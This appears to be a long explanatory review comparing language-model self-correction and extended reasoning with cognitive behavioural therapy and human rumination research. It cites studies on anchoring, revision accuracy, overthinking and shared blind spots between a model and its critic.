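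In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The average guesses were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for a similar effect in eight models that graded texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the text came with a note that described it as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. The average grade from Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by 0.71 points, although other details in the note could explain part of the drop.

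Reflection did not help in the one grading task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when it had to analyze the text step by step, and by 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard earlier scores. But the same warning worked when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages by whether they complied with rules. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning, but did not reduce it on average with the warning. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that other research is also divided. Some experiments found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models.

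Results are better for some other biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between pairs of answers designed to trigger seven biases, such as a preference for longer answers or confident wording. Each model then checked its choice for the relevant bias and chose again. This improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. Yin and colleagues suggest that models already contain knowledge of such biases but don't use it unless prompted, which is close to the definition of a distortion.

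The models had help because the prompt named the bias to look for. On pairs designed to trigger a preference for longer answers, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when the prompt named the bias, but only to 94.8% when it looked for "any systematic bias" instead. Therapists give similar help when they teach clients the names of common distortions.

When wrong answers cited invented studies, Claude initially made 106 mistakes in 500 choices, and examining its choices corrected only 28 of them. Typically it recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still judged its choice to be unbiased. A warning before the first choice corrected 62 of the 106. A model may find it easier to justify a choice it has already made than to see how that choice arose.

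Yin and colleagues also described the first choice to Claude Opus 4.6 either as its own or as another model's, and the results differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that describing a judgment as the model's own is not enough to make the model defend it. The result doesn't contradict Tsui, who tested much older models and moved the error from one turn to another rather than only describing its author differently.

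Sometimes a model can't correct a bias by reviewing its answer, because the biasing fact is still in its context. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models decisions such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender. They then told the models to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them. This reduced some of the average differences between groups, but it moved individual answers further from those the models gave when race and gender were left out. For GPT-4.1, the average distance on a log-odds scale was 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when it was told to answer as if it didn't know them.

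People also find it hard to set aside something they know. But a model, unlike a client in therapy, can consult a copy of itself that never received the information. When Christian and Mazor gave the models such a copy's answer, the models mostly adopted it and no longer significantly favored any group.

### What would you tell a friend?

In 2014, the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested for a similar gap in people. They had participants think about a conflict of their own or someone else's and measured how wisely they reasoned. Both younger and older adults reasoned more wisely about other people's conflicts. The effect is known as Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave excellent advice but managed his own affairs badly.

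The effect is real but small. *Do bystanders always see more than the players* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies and found an average difference of 0.317 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.209 to 0.424. This may be an overestimate, because the paper did not test for publication bias and the effect was about twice as large in samples of under 100 people as in bigger ones.

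The human experiments also differ from Tsui's in that they measure wise reasoning, which includes considering other points of view, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for a compromise. Quarrels have no answer that can be marked correct, so these experiments don't show that people are more often right about a friend's problems than about their own.

Lin and colleagues describe a study in which people who practiced thinking about their daily conflicts in the third person came to reason more wisely than people who used the first person. The friend question in CBT and moving a model's mistake into the user's message are remedies that change the point of view in much the same way.

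But the causes are different. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that researchers typically attribute the human gap to psychological distance, because people are less involved in someone else's conflict and can take a broader view of it. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox*, studied 399 people and found that differences in positive mood and in self-transcendence, a focus beyond one's own concerns, could explain the gap. A therapy client may also be reluctant to give up a core belief they have held for years.

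Tsui's results can be explained without assuming that a model has a personal history or a self-image to protect. The blind spot shrinks when a model gets one extra word, or a few thousand examples of corrections on unrelated subjects. People contribute to it indirectly by preferring polished answers, but that is a fact about the training data, not about how the model regards itself. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) similarly cautions that, for biases in general, similar behavior in people and models is not evidence of the same underlying process.

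This makes the friend question useful to developers, even though the psychology behind it doesn't apply to models. Presenting a model's draft to it as someone else's work takes little effort and can expose errors that the model has the knowledge to catch. It won't help with facts the model never learned, or with errors the model accepts no matter who seems to have made them.

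## When a second look improves an answer

Tsui's test contained only wrong answers, so a model could not lose a correct answer by reconsidering. In ordinary use, most of a good model's first answers are right, and reconsidering can make them wrong. Revision is worthwhile only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

### Repairs and damage

Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. On a second look, it repairs a share r of its wrong answers and damages a share d of its right ones. Then

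new accuracy = a + (1 − a)r − ad.

Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than ad, where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and d is the share of right answers it damages. A model with 90% accuracy gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones in every 100. If it repairs 4 of the 10 and damages 5 of the 90, its accuracy falls to 89%, even though it repaired 40% of its mistakes and damaged under 6% of its right answers. At 90% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the damage rate for revision to help.

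Revision improves a model's accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of right answers it damages, where a is the model's initial accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. A model with 95% accuracy that damages more than one in 19 of its right answers will end up worse even if it repairs every mistake.

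*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how revision changed the answers of models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35.0% of its mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B corrected the same share on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model had been right only 17% of the time at first, and the larger one 89%.

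Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On BoolQ, prompts that pushed harder for a change increased the errors that revision introduced more than the errors it fixed.

### Early successes that used the answer key

In 2023, several research groups reported that models could greatly improve their reasoning by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments stopped the revisions once the model's answer matched the answer key. A correct answer could never be revised into a wrong one, so accuracy could only stay the same or rise. This is like a therapist questioning only the thoughts they already know to be false.

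When an answer key determined whether GPT-3.5 kept its answer, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy instead fell to 38.1% after one round. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 91.5% without it.

Reitich used GPT-4's scores to work out how many answers it corrected and how many it spoiled. The model got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of revision without the answer key. It had only nine mistakes to correct, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. With the key, it ended with 195 right answers, which means it corrected four mistakes and spoiled no right answers.

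The prompt may have been part of the problem. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. More neutral prompts did not help either. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer could be correct or incorrect, its accuracy on the same problems still fell from 91.5% to 88.0%.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports a different flaw in a writing task where models had to use 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't clearly require every word, and the model learned of this requirement only from the feedback. In the paper's replication, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement at the start raised it to 81.8% without revision, and revising those drafts lowered it to 75.1%.

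These results come from models several generations old, but they are still a good reason to ask what the second prompt added to the first.

### Answers that a model can check

Cognitive restructuring depends on evidence. A student can check "I always fail" against last year's marks, but it is much harder to find a record that settles "I am inadequate". If the same is true of models, revision should help most where the model can check its answer against something in the question.

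Stav and colleagues tested this on five models and seven test sets, with the same model writing and critiquing each answer. The task with the most easily checked answers was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true", and the model must choose values that make every clause true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the list.

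The table gives some of their results, including those on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The BBEH results cover multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and the HLE results cover only multiple-choice questions. Repairs and damage are shares of all questions.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
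|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.62% | 32.50% | 2.10% | 64.96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.64% | 17.90% | 0.00% | 93.59% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open-ended | 35.34% | 14.10% | 2.40% | 46.99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.00% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple-choice | 84.00% | 4.00% | 2.93% | 85.07% |
| Mistral Large, HLE multiple-choice | 9.50% | 9.00% | 6.00% | 12.50% |

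On SAT, Mistral corrected about half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on SAT, but on the multiple-choice BBEH questions it did so for 38% of them and corrected 20% of its wrong answers.

A higher score after revision doesn't always mean that a model can tell good answers from bad. Mistral improved by three points on HLE although it abandoned 63% of its right answers. Its score could still rise because more than 90% of its first answers were wrong, so it had few right answers to lose.

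Stav and colleagues also compared gains across the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each task's answers were to verify. The correlation between this rating and the average gain was 0.65, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For example, scores rose 12.7 points on calculations with times and dates but fell 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which offer little to check.

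Some tasks didn't fit this pattern. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines many clues about who has what, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a below-average rating for verifiability. They had the highest rating for the amount of reasoning required, and that rating also correlated with gains (0.54). Dyck languages, a bracket-matching task, had the highest verifiability rating but gained only 3.1 points. The pattern supports the prediction from therapy but doesn't establish it, because it rests on only 23 tasks and the ratings came from models.

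The SAT result also has the kind of weakness Huang and colleagues described. The first prompt was a request for values that satisfied every clause, and the second contained an instruction to check the clauses one by one. Including that instruction in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain without a second prompt.

A model has less to check when a task has no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the board and away from others. When Claude Haiku reviewed its clues, it changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and its average rose from 1.198 to 1.289, so frequent changes are not always harmful. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting.

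### Strong models have less to repair

When a stronger model rechecks its answers, it has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers it could spoil. Its remaining mistakes may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked them to recheck the ones they got wrong. DeepSeek's chat model, which answered 94.0% of the problems correctly, fixed 16.7% of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 answered 66.4% correctly and fixed 26.8% of its mistakes, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 70.4% correctly and fixed 29.1%.

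Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from faulty logic or misreading the problem. However, the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek made only 30. It repaired five of the 30, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes the rates of both weaker models.

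Revision is riskier for a strong model even if the paradox isn't real, because the model has more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair. DeepSeek made five repairs, so it would lose overall if it damaged six of its 470 right answers, or 1.3%. GPT-3.5 made 45 repairs, so it could damage 13% of its right answers and still gain overall. Li didn't ask the models to recheck right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would have gained overall.

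Tie and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult test sets. With chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own answer, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers (r) and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong (d). If these rates stay constant, revision stops raising accuracy once the accuracy of the first answers reaches r/(r + d), which is about 84% here. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), accuracy would also settle at this level over repeated rounds of revision.

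The CorrectBench benchmark covers 11 correction methods. On most tasks, they changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, classed in the study as a reasoning model, very little, probably because it already did much of this checking before it answered. The largest average gains came on GPQA, a set of difficult questions, where one method without outside tools raised accuracy from 18.56% to 40.69%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A first score below that suggests a problem with the original prompt or with how the models gave their answers, and the second attempt may have fixed that problem rather than improved the reasoning.

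Newer models can still gain from a second look on hard problems. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose between designs for a computer system with the help of a simulator that contained a deliberate error. The error made the simulator recommend the wrong design in half of the problems, and changed its figures but not its recommendation in the rest. Each model chose a design, then reviewed its choice without feedback on whether it was right.

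When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its 174 choices, it corrected 31 wrong ones and changed 10 right ones to wrong, which raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 from right to wrong, so it gained only one point. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, improved mainly by accepting sound recommendations that they had first rejected.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty part of the simulator's code in 80% of conversations, but in only 4% during its first turn. The review prompt, which asked about the simulator's limitations, apparently led it to check evidence that had been available all along, much as a thought record does for the student. The prompt also gave the model more time and cast doubt on its choice, and Hwang and colleagues did not test these effects separately.

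### Which part does the work?

A model that reviews its answer also rereads the question, writes more text and makes another attempt, so a better answer doesn't prove that the critique helped. In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired 29.1% when asked to check and correct them. It may have fixed many of them by solving the problems again.

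Researchers have the same difficulty with CBT. Its main components include cognitive restructuring and behavioral activation, in which clients plan activities that bring pleasure or a sense of achievement. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* describes a change in thinking as the assumed mechanism of recovery, but if a client recovers after receiving both components, either could be responsible.

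In 1996, the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues compared cognitive therapy for depression with one of its components, behavioral activation, and found that the component alone did about as well as the full treatment. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation*, a protocol for a review of such trials, notes that the study was too small to detect small differences. A later, larger trial also found behavioral activation no worse than cognitive therapy, and a study of internet-based CBT found that behavioral activation contributed to the benefit but the cognitive component did not.

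The psychologists Richard Longmore and Michael Worrell asked in the title of their 2007 evidence review whether therapists need to challenge thoughts. One reply is that activity can change thoughts too. A person who expects to enjoy nothing but then enjoys a walk has new evidence against that thought. *Effectiveness of a Novel Integrative Online Treatment for Depression (Deprexis)* describes strong evidence that restructuring is effective, but controversy over whether it is necessary.

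The trials don't show that critique is useless for models, because they measured depression, not the accuracy of people's beliefs. They also don't show that test results work better than reflection. Running a model's code resembles a behavioral experiment, which checks a prediction, but not behavioral activation, which gets people doing more.

The method of these studies applies to AI models better than their results do. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends testing components that researchers can deliver independently and expect to work in different ways. For a model, this could mean comparing revisions with and without a critique, and with and without a test result, while keeping the amount of computation the same.

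In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared revising an answer with answering again. Five models did each task ten times, either with their first answer in view or without it. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, no model did significantly better with its first answer in view, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse (80.9% against 82.9%). On questions about the order of events, Claude did slightly better (54.8% against 53.0%) and the others showed no significant difference. When the models estimated a reviewer's rating from the text of a film review, seeing their first answer made all five less accurate.

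People did better than the models under the same procedure. Paid annotators raised their average accuracy on the mathematical questions from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the accuracy of the more recent GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The prompt asked both people and models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. A more neutral prompt reduced the harm on film ratings but did not remove it.

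On the mathematical questions, the models were 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so they could detect their mistakes to some extent. But their first answers were 75% to 95% accurate, or 3 to 18 right answers for every wrong one. Many changes to a wrong answer also just replace it with another wrong answer. A model can therefore be fairly good at detecting mistakes without improving its accuracy.

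Tao and colleagues argue that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer unless the model receives new information. This is too strong as a general rule. A SAT problem contains everything needed to check an answer, so a model that hasn't checked every clause can learn something by doing so. The argument is more plausible for a film rating, where a second reading doesn't test the first.

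Taking the most common of several independent answers can also beat more elaborate forms of critique. When Huang and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT debate their answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers raised it to 88.2%. Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, so some of their gains might have come from extra attempts.

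### Evidence from outside

For a model, the nearest equivalent of the student's next quiz is external feedback, such as test results for its code. Tie and colleagues tested one method, Reflexion, with and without outside tools. On a set of harder mathematics problems, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.0% without the tools and rose to 81.4% with them. On questions that require combining several facts, it fell from 80.8% to 69.5% without them and rose to 88.0% with them. The version with tools did better on all six test sets where they tried both versions.

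Reflexion's designers intended it to use tools, so it was at a disadvantage without them. Other methods did well without tools. On GSM8K, chain-of-verification averaged 92.2%, higher than any method with tools, while one method that used tools lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 77.5%. Tie and colleagues used only about 100 questions from each test set, so small differences could be due to chance.

Even one piece of outside information can help. Tao and colleagues told models whether each first answer was right, but not what the right answer was. This improved accuracy over unaided reflection for all five models, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. Much of the gain came from not replacing right answers with wrong ones, as models kept at least 97% of the answers they had been told were right.

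The same information was less useful for repairs. A model that rules out its first choice on a four-option question and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% of its mistakes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but Llama 3.1 405B repaired only 16.8%, which is worse than guessing. The message was always true here, unlike many objections from users.

More detailed feedback helps only if a model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a set number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in only 17.4%.

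The gaps remained when models started from the same draft. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, both revised drafts that GLM-4 had written. Llama reached the required length and kept the required phrases in 85.4% of cases, while GLM-4 did so in 8.3%. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complicated rules, also gave models detailed reports of their violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57%.

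Feedback can also be wrong. Some systems have a model write tests for its own code. *ExeCRE* (2026) examined one such method, ConTested, and found that the method flagged many programs that were already correct. ConTested's accuracy stayed below that of the unrevised code. A stronger model or a person refined the tests in the original version of ConTested, but in this experiment the same model both wrote and modified the tests.

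## When longer reflection stops helping

A reasoning model can reopen the same question dozens of times before it answers, while a person who asks a model to recheck its answer usually does so only once or twice. Clinicians have long known that going over a problem repeatedly can help people or harm them, and their research suggests which kinds of repetition might help a model.

### Rumination in people

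The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues defined depressive rumination as "passively and repetitively focusing on one's symptoms of distress" and the circumstances around them (quoted in Watkins, 2008, *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*). The student who got 42% on an exam would be ruminating if they spent the evening asking why they always feel like this.

Rumination worsens depression, increases negative thinking and impairs problem solving, according to *Rethinking Rumination* (Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky, 2008). In Nolen-Hoeksema's theory, low mood brings negative memories and expectations to mind, which lower the mood further, and attention to one's own symptoms strengthens this cycle. *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* cites an experiment in which rumination worsened the mood of depressed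 participants and distraction improved it.

But repetitive thought can also help people plan ahead and recover from upsetting events. Watkins reviewed research on helpful and harmful repetitive thought and found that the outcome depends partly on how negative the thoughts are, the person's mood and circumstances, and whether the thinking is abstract or concrete. Abstract thinking is about causes and meanings, and concrete thinking is about details and next steps. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as an example of concrete thinking.

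In experiments that directed people to think either concretely or abstractly, those who thought concretely solved social problems better and recovered better from failure, often when both groups' thoughts were equally negative. Watkins suggests that concrete thinking supplies details a person can act on, while abstract thinking makes it easier to conclude "I am worthless" from one failure.

If the psychotherapy analogy holds, rechecking should help a model when it involves a specific new test, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, but should add nothing when the model only reopens a settled question, however often it does so.

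### What DeepSeek-R1 goes back over

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* divides R1's reasoning into stages. The model defines the problem, works out a first answer, reconsiders it in one or more "reconstruction cycles", and then gives a final answer. The researchers wrote rules for recognizing each stage and had GPT-4o apply them to 400 samples of R1's reasoning from four kinds of task.

In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and R1 had to find the total. It worked out that the answer was 3, then checked three times what "half that much" referred to and got 3 each time. The researchers call this rumination, after the way a cow rechews its cud, so the term implies nothing about mood.

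On a harder problem, R1 correctly found 720 ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them sitting together. It then tried fixing one person's seat, got 240, and kept returning to both methods. By its twentieth cycle, it had reached a third answer, 480.

Both examples are concrete in Watkins's sense. R1 repeated itself even though its questions about wording and seats were specific. Abstract and repetitive thinking tend to go together in people, but a model's reasoning can apparently be both concrete and repetitive.

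The researchers measured rumination by how often five-word sequences recurred and how varied the vocabulary was. On harder mathematics problems, R1 repeated itself more and used a narrower range of words. These measures only detect repeated wording, so they would miss a check that R1 repeated in new words and could count a useful recalculation as rumination if it reused old phrases.

The researchers collected 50 attempts at each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and sorted the attempts at each problem by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, and the average across all 30 followed the same pattern. On multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits. For numbers in between, accuracy again rose and then fell as the attempts got longer. The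 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this pattern from many other studies.

The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also rises and then falls as its reasoning gets longer, even though its reasoning is shorter than R1's and lacks the repeated rechecking. This is a reason to doubt that the loops cause the decline.

### Does length cause the errors?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 words of reasoning on easy problems and solves 95% of them, but writes 10,000 words on hard problems and solves 30%. Its long answers will be wrong far more often than its short ones, even if the extra words do no harm. Shortening the long answers might make them worse.

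*Know When to Stop* (2026) sorted 960 attempts at AIME problems by length and found that accuracy fell as length rose. It took this as confirmation that the extra working was largely unproductive, but the comparison doesn't show that, because the longest attempts may have been at the hardest problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that models generate more hypotheses both when problems are harder and when the working is longer, which fits this explanation.

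The AIME experiment with R1 avoids part of the difficulty by comparing attempts at the same problem, but it's still unclear whether longer reflection causes the wrong answers. The researchers suggest two causes of long wrong answers. R1 may start with a bad idea and keep trying to make it work, in which case the bad start causes the length. Or it may reach the right answer and then reject it, and the extra reflection is harmful only in this case.

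There are other possible explanations for the decline. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes it to limits on a model's attention, and cites other researchers who attribute it to small errors that accumulate with each step. It also describes research on "underthinking", in which wrong answers contained far more switches between ideas than right ones did because models dropped promising ideas too early. Underthinking is nearly the opposite of rumination, but it also produces long wrong answers.

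A better test is to stop the same attempt at different points, which keeps the problem and the line of reasoning the same. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped each attempt at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each one. Across six models, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the full reasoning was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

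This is the best evidence here that extra reasoning can itself do harm, but nobody could recover the whole nine points in practice. Guan and colleagues located each peak afterwards, using the right answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Most of the later steps also changed nothing. On the MATH-500 problems, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the peak, but the loss was only 1.83 points. On GPQA's difficult science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and the loss was 16.98 points.

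In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate these cases into "verbose" overthinking, which leaves a right answer intact, and "harmful" overthinking, which overturns it. They mostly tested models that reason about images. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average, but identifying that answer requires the answer key, as did the early self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticized.

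Some of those first correct points could have been lucky guesses. But if luck were the main explanation, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Caldarella and colleagues instead found it in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 24% of free-form ones.

In a further test, early stopping that doesn't use the answer key cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. A shorter limit saves time but doesn't help a model identify which of its answers to keep.

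### How often a change of course helps

R1's checks of the robe problem produced nothing new. The "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported was supposed to be different, because the model broke off and started again. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether such moments improve answers. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with DeepSeek's algorithm, and also trained the smallest on cryptic crosswords and on Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. They collected more than a million samples of the models' reasoning from successive stages of training.

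The model's written reasoning counted as a shift only if it contained both a phrase such as "wait" and a real change of plan, such as a new method. GPT-4o judged whether it met both conditions, and on mathematics problems it agreed with the majority of human raters about as well as experts agree with one another.

Only 6.31% of the samples contained a shift, and shifts didn't become more common or more useful with training. A shift means a change of plan, so R1's frequent "wait" doesn't count when the model only rechecks the same step, as in the robe problem. The mathematics prompt also limited the models to 750 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room to start again.

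Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, was right 2.57% of the time with a shift and 16.44% without one. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because more than four-fifths of its shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved either way. On mathematics alone, it was right 14.4% of the time with a shift and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap narrowed to about 8 percentage points. They found no clear difference on crosswords with the same analysis.

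Even the 8-point gap doesn't show that changing course does harm. A model may change its plan because the first one was failing, and such an attempt is more likely to end badly whatever the model does next. But the results do count against the idea that models can dependably correct themselves this way.

Telling the model to reconsider worked better. A second pass with a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised Qwen's accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. But the paper's counts imply that the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the right ones to wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would have become less accurate.

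### Hints and repeated rounds

A model might keep reflecting without making progress simply because it doesn't know what is wrong with its answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models some of that information by showing them their wrong reasoning together with the right answer. They told each model to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

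Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. That average includes questions the models had already answered correctly, so they corrected more than 4.4% of their mistakes. However, they would probably have corrected some of these on any second try.

Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many of the long hints repeated fragments or continued the text of the problem. To check whether harder questions explained this pattern, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read 100 examples of similar difficulty. In these examples, the long hints were mostly noisy and unsuccessful, while short, targeted ones led to correct answers.

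This looks much like Watkins's distinction between vague and concrete thinking, but the evidence is thin. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and a keyword analysis found little difference between the hints that worked and those that didn't.

Repeated self-correction sometimes levels off instead of making outputs worse. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to make its answers less biased or its text less toxic. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best performance in the first round and stayed there. When it rewrote toxic text, the toxicity fell and leveled off within six rounds on average. The model's uncertainty also fell from round to round, and Liu and colleagues argue that this made its outputs vary less and less.

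A model's answer can be stable and still be wrong. The stability also depended on the instructions. When Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction partway through, the model's activations immediately moved toward toxicity, despite the earlier rounds.

### What keeps the repetition going

In Nolen-Hoeksema's theory, low mood and attention to oneself keep rumination going. But R1 was rechecking problems about bolts of fiber and seats at a table. Ordinary features of training and use can explain why a model repeats itself.

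Training is one reason models keep reflecting after it stops helping. R1-Zero's reward included no penalty for length, so unnecessary checks did not lower it. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's crossword training, part of the reward increased with the length of the working.

Chance also affects how much of the working comes after the peak. When Guan and colleagues compared pairs of attempts by the same model at the same question, that share differed by 20 percentage points on average.

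Some tasks are also beyond the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never solved Rush Hour, and it changed course in 14.3% of its attempts, compared with 2.6% of its attempts at mathematics. This resembles control theory, an account of human repetition that Watkins prefers to Nolen-Hoeksema's. According to control theory, people keep returning to a problem until they reach their goal or give it up. The theory can apply to goals unrelated to mood.

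Control theory doesn't explain the robe problem, because R1 kept checking after it had reached the answer. The researchers also noticed that R1 often expressed confidence in a step and then examined it again. It seems to lack a reliable signal that it has finished.

A therapist can help someone who ruminates by turning "why" questions into "how" questions. R1 already asks concrete questions, so developers may gain more by improving when it stops. Guan and colleagues calculated that deciding during the reasoning when to stop could, in principle, preserve more accuracy than setting a limit beforehand. They tested one published method that does this, and it preserved less accuracy than they had calculated was possible.

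## When the critic shares the author's blind spots

A therapist helps a client partly by being a different person. A student who thinks "I always fail" may go over an exam all evening without once considering last year's passes. The therapist hasn't spent years interpreting events through the belief "I am inadequate", and so can notice the omission more easily. The therapist doesn't have to be cleverer than the client, but must not share the belief that leads the client to overlook the passes. A therapist who also believed that one bad mark proves a person inadequate would probably not question the student's thought.

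When a model critiques its own answer, the critic has the same weights as the author, including any false information or bad habits from training. Suppose a model learned the wrong year for a battle and gives that year in an answer. When someone asks it to check, the year matches what it learned. This is a shared blind spot, an error that author and critic both accept because they have the same weights, training or habits. SafeguardGPT was open to this problem because one model played the chatbot, the therapist and the critic.

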